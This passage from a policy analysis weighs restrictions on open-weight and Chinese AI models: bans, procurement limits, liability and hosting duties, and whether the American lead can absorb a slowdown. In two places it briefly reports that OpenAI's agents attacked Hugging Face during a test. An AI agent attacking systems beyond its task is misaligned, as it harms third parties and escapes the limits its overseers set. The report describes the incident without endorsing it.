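Gomes's evidence for displacement includes smuggled chips, employees who use forbidden chatbots, and free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run models on home computers. This shows that people find ways around restrictions. To show that a restriction makes matters worse, Gomes would also need evidence that the displaced activity does more harm than the restriction prevents. In the earlier identity-check example, 30 of 100 harmful requests moved to an uncensored model. The check increased total harm only if that model could do more than about 43 percent of the tasks it received. Restrictions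 could therefore backfire where weaker models are good enough, as with simple hacking, but are much less likely to where they aren't.

The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, from July 2026, argues that societies adapt best to AI when it improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would come as a shock. The Economist also expects any block to fail in the end, because chip shortages and defences against distillation will delay Chinese laboratories by a year at most. But it supports testing models before release, then releasing them in stages to trusted institutions. Industry bodies would do the technical work under government oversight, as they do in American finance and electric power. The article objects to permanent restriction, so it doesn't support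 the case against a month's delay.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against countries dropping safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if the lead lasts, because a lead of a few months isn't worth giving up safety rules. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Abiri also doubts that rules slow companies down much, citing a review of research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

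The 2 percent figure understates the gap, which was still about four to six months on general benchmarks in 2026. This weakens Abiri's evidence more than the conclusion, because a six-month lead is also short.

Abiri, Gomes and The Economist all accept that AI abilities spread quickly, so they disagree mostly about what rules are for. A rule meant to stop an American developer from losing control of its own system can succeed even though a Chinese model is free to download, but a rule meant to keep an ability away from everyone can work only until an open-weight model has that ability.

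Özcan and colleagues object more to how uneven the rules are than to how strict they are. One company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. They would require every developer, whatever its ideology or commercial interests, to show that it can manage the risks before publishing weights. This would remove the advantage that the American framework gives open models by exempting them from review, but it would not affect laboratories whose governments don't require such evidence.

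### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The argument became more urgent in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within a day, the model overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of coding for web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

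The best argument for restricting foreign models comes from the economics of pollution. When a charge on pollution shifts production abroad, which economists call leakage, the usual remedy is to charge imports too. Similarly, American developers of closed models bear the cost of safety work and government review, and their customers can switch to a foreign model whose developer bears less of that cost. If the foreign developer also distilled the American model, the American company has paid part of its competitor's development costs.

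A government can collect a tariff on steel at the border, but it would be harder to collect one on an open-weight model like Kimi, which a company in Ohio may already have on its own server.

On 24 July, two groups of companies opposed restrictions on open-weight models. Nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of them out of business and hand the market to Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026). In a joint letter, 32 companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, argued that open weights let customers match the model to the task, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). They also argued that closed models are not inherently safe,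 because a few of them would become single points of failure. Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026) reports that the companies also feared restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems.

The signatories admitted that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They could point to Hugging Face, which had just used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents. They asked the government to address unlawful distillation through targeted legal measures, because developers also use one model's outputs to train or test another for ordinary, lawful purposes.

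Most of the companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many of the letter's supporters want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI signed the letter late, but The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese models, which undercut their prices. The day before the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about a ban. Both reports can be true, since Brockman was speaking only about himself.

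The Times also reported that the White House preferred banning specific models to banning all Chinese ones. By mid-October it had done neither, and no Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less urgent. Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut how much reasoning distillers could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. If that holds up, the case for a ban based on theft will weaken with each new generation of models.

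### What a ban could reach

The Entity List would be an odd choice because it wouldn't stop an American from running Moonshot's Kimi model. Sanctions go further and might deter large companies from using Kimi at all. But someone who downloads the weights pays Moonshot nothing, so there is no payment to block.

A ban on using Chinese models would work best on American cloud hosts, which handle nearly half of OpenRouter's traffic to those models. Their customers could move to hosts abroad unless the ban also covered those hosts. Most established companies would obey the ban because they have auditors and lawyers and would risk a lot by breaking it. Apple and Google could remove Chinese chatbots from their app stores, and Hugging Face could take down the models' official pages.

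Europe has already tried app-store restrictions. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours and that authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated the company after its January 2025 launch, but that anyone could still download the weights. People also share the files through mirror sites and torrents, which no single company can shut down.

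A ban would therefore stop banks and software startups but not fraudsters with a copy at home. If it is meant to prevent misuse, it removes the users who caused the least concern. It would be more useful to a government worried about hidden flaws in software used by hospitals or power companies, because those organizations are easy to identify and likely to comply.

It would also do little to weaken the Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek earns nothing when an American host sells DeepSeek's models, so it would lose only its direct customers. Moonshot would have more to lose if it wins the share of hosts' revenue it has been asking for. The Economist expects China's home market to keep the country's model-makers going.

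How badly a ban would hurt the startups depends on what they could use instead, such as American open-weight models. Reflection AI, a startup in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first, Beam, in early October. It has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each query, which makes it fairly cheap to run. If models like Beam become good enough, most startups would survive a ban. If they don't, some companies would pay far more for a closed model, and the warning about handing the market to Anthropic would look more reasonable.

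Congress has focused on the government's own purchases. On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would apply similar limits to the Defense Department. It names ten Chinese developers and covers "derivative" models made from theirs by further training, distillation, compression or merging.

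These proposals are easier to enforce than a general ban because the government can ask its suppliers what their products run on. They could still affect companies well beyond the defence industry. Under the Senate's wording, Harvey probably couldn't sell the Pentagon its legal model based on Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters couldn't sell its Qwen-based document reviewer. A company with both government and private customers may find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere, and Zhou expects some to do so. Proving that a supplier has lied could be hard, though. Configuration files revealed Rakuten's use of DeepSeek V3, but a company could remove such traces.

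### Designing rules around the gap

Instead of trying to close the gap, governments can choose rules that achieve something despite it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties on large developers | Laboratories with staff, assets or customers in the country | Foreign publishers of weights, developers below the size threshold, people who modify models |
| Registration of models | Developers and hosts that operate openly | Anonymous uploaders and users of unregistered copies |
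| Conditions for publishing weights | Developers about to publish a model near the frontier | Laboratories whose governments set no conditions, and everyone with a model already published |
| Duties on hosting sites | Hugging Face, GitHub and cloud companies | Torrents, foreign mirrors and home computers |
| Liability for those who deploy models | Businesses that sell products built on a model | Criminals and private users |
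| Antitrust relief in return for safe open releases | Companies that accept the deal | Companies that refuse it, and foreign laboratories |

One advantage of regulating large developers is that new abilities usually appear at a few companies first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. The usual objection, that such a law would burden the companies that are already the most careful, is weaker for dangers that arise inside a laboratory. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, customers' freedom to choose another model made no difference, so customers switching to unregulated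 models would not undermine a rule on how developers run such tests.

Registration gives a government information but not control. China has required exporters of certain AI technologies to register transfers abroad since 16 October, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way for Beijing to gather data before deciding what to license. A safety register could record each published model's maker, parent model and test results, so that hosts could refuse anything unlisted. But someone who uploads an uncensored model anonymously has no reason to register it, and even a tiny change to the weights produces a different file.

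Tse and colleagues make the best case for setting conditions before weights are published. A developer who waits can still release the weights later, but can't take them back after release. Tse and colleagues would therefore have developers of open-weight models act on earlier warning signs than developers of closed models. They would consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope, as well as what the model can do. They would apply this only to models near the frontier, which exempts the thousands of small models that pose little additional risk.

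Release conditions are weak because a single developer can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose five laboratories could publish equally dangerous models, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five do so is only 33 percent. Even at 95 percent each, it is 77 percent. Release conditions are therefore more likely to delay dangerous releases than to prevent them, unless the governments that oversee all the leading laboratories enforce them.

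CEPS prefers to put duties on the sites that distribute models, because the EU can reach these companies even when it can't reach the developer. Hugging Face, for example, could check for known dangerous models and remove them. This would make such models harder to find, but many have already spread to other platforms, so determined users would still get them. CEPS also wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

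Liability rules work without reaching a model's developer. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, businesses that deploy a modified model are responsible for defects in their products. A company that removes a model's safeguards and sells the result may have to compensate the people it harms, so it has a reason to test the model first. Liability does not deter fraudsters, who already ignore criminal law. Duties on deployers also need to be strict enough to avoid backfiring in the way Laufer and colleagues modelled.

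A government could also offer companies antitrust relief on the condition that they publish a well-tested open-weight model, which would give customers an alternative to Chinese weights. Companies want this relief because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how fast to develop or release their products. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination needed to slow AI down is legally difficult without government support.

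A company would accept the deal only if the relief were worth more than the revenue it lost by publishing, so the deal would probably produce good second-rank models and not the best ones. Companies allowed to agree to slow down together might also be able to keep their prices up, which antitrust law exists to prevent. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

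### How much slowing down a lead allows

Amodei (2026) also offers a way to estimate how strict the rules can be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.

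How much of frontier models' lead over open-weight models a rule uses up depends on what the rule delays. The voluntary American review takes up to 30 days, which is a quarter of the lead by Epoch AI's four-month estimate and a sixth by its stricter six-month estimate.

That overstates the effect of the review, which delays sales but not development. The company can go on training its next model while the government tests the current one, so a 30-day review of every model makes each only 30 days late. The delays would add up only if the company stopped work during each review, in which case four reviews would use up a four-month lead.

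A review also delays distillation, since a competitor can't train on a model's answers until it can use the model. If a Chinese laboratory's next model depended entirely on those answers, it would be 30 days late too, and the American lead would still be four months. If half of its progress depended on them, it would be 15 days late, and the lead would shrink by 15 days, about an eighth.

Slowing development itself uses up more of the lead. Suppose American laboratories are four months ahead and cut their speed to three quarters while Chinese ones continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month and disappears after 16 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so safety researchers gain four months. At half speed, the lead lasts eight months and the gain is again four. Whatever slower speed the Americans choose, the time they gain before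 the lead disappears equals the lead they started with, which is Amodei's point.

The limit is looser if the followers depend on the leader, because they have less to copy when American models improve more slowly. If cutting American speed to three quarters also reduces Chinese speed to seven eighths, the lead lasts 32 months and the gain is eight months, twice the original lead.

Either way, a lead of four to six months is less than Amodei wants. The September essay says that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The lead is too short to allow that much delay unless it grows or China slows down too. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft and distillation, and an attempt at international coordination, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic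 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic had already argued in May that democracies must keep their lead, above all in computing power. The company would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't change how much delay the lead allows.

Qian, who also wrote the account of China's resale services, thinks the United States' lead over China will never seem large enough for it to slow down. When Qian visited Washington, several people said the country would need a bigger lead to feel comfortable doing so, but nobody could say how big. Judging by American policy, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". Epoch AI's index has consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win.

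Qian attributes this to arguments about advantages that matter less than they seem to:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace the advanced chips it lacks.
- Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China collects a lot of data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

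Qian thinks none of these advantages would let China overtake the United States during a modest slowdown. People can then use "get ahead first" to argue against any rule at any time.

Qian doesn't refute Amodei's arithmetic that a country will fall behind if it slows down by more than its lead while its rival keeps going. But a government could also use that arithmetic to calculate how much lead a proposed rule would use up. A 30-day review would use up at most a month. The United States has that much lead by every estimate in this debate, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject the review. A year's slowdown would take at least twice the lead the United States probably has, so the worry about China is justified in that case.

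Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's argument treats the lead as one number, although a country can lead in some abilities and not others. Bauschard also finds it unclear how a small advantage in the best models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The benchmark results support the first objection, since GLM-5.2's lag varied widely from test to test. A government worried about hacking should therefore compare a proposed delay with the lag in hacking rather than the average lag.

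### A head start for defenders

A lag can also be useful because it gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses first. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was meant to give them that time, and CEPS calls it a possible template for sharing dangerous abilities with defenders before attackers get them.

Restricting access probably lengthens the head start over open-weight models, because it also delays distillation. CEPS wrote in June that, in its pessimistic scenario, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would appear within 18 months. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that the head start lasted only about five months.

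The head start helps defenders more when they can act quickly. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches users, as the Firefox test showed, so the head start is most useful for software whose maker can update millions of machines in days. It does little for old equipment that nobody updates. It may help even less against biological weapons, because new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could take longer to put in place than the lag lasts.

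CEPS also asks who counts as a defender. The first companies to get Mythos were giants such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access. A hospital or a small software firm had to hope that others would protect it. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that Washington could cut off foreign users overnight. The July letter's best argument is that an open-weight model may be the only strong one available to defenders whom Anthropic leaves out. But releasing such a model also gives it to attackers on the same day.

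A limited release would let the government test a model for 30 days while hospitals, software makers and power companies use it to look for weaknesses in their systems. This would give them an extra month to protect themselves before the model goes on general sale. The developer would lose some sales but no development time.

### Signs that China may limit its own releases

Most of these arguments assume that Chinese laboratories will keep publishing strong models. President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, but in the same speech he warned about how fast AI was advancing. Since then the Chinese government has begun to treat its best models as technology worth protecting.

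On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters. The ranking test could cover many other models, because a top-ten place on a single measure, such as safety or volume of use, might be enough. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft would also ban some exports outright, including technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or government systems.

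The draft leaves several ways for models to reach users abroad. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says that access through apps and paid interfaces would stay unrestricted. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. Developers could also design models with just under two trillion parameters. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source releases. If the final rules grant these generously, the licence requirement would be little more than a formality. In early December the controls were still a proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

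Chinese companies have begun to act more cautiously anyway. Ding and Anderson reported in November (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*) that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Commercial motives may partly explain this, since Alibaba was already moving towards closed releases.

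These changes weaken the claim that American restraint is pointless because China will never restrain itself, but they don't show that China accepts the American case for slowing down. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the research firm Trivium, says Beijing takes AI risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face are now built on Chinese base models, and Beijing would lose some of the influence this gives it if it closed those base models.

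Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases, and that Beijing would then stop them without telling other countries what had happened. Foreign governments would have little time to prepare. The capability lag would start to grow, but lawful users and criminals would keep the versions they already had.
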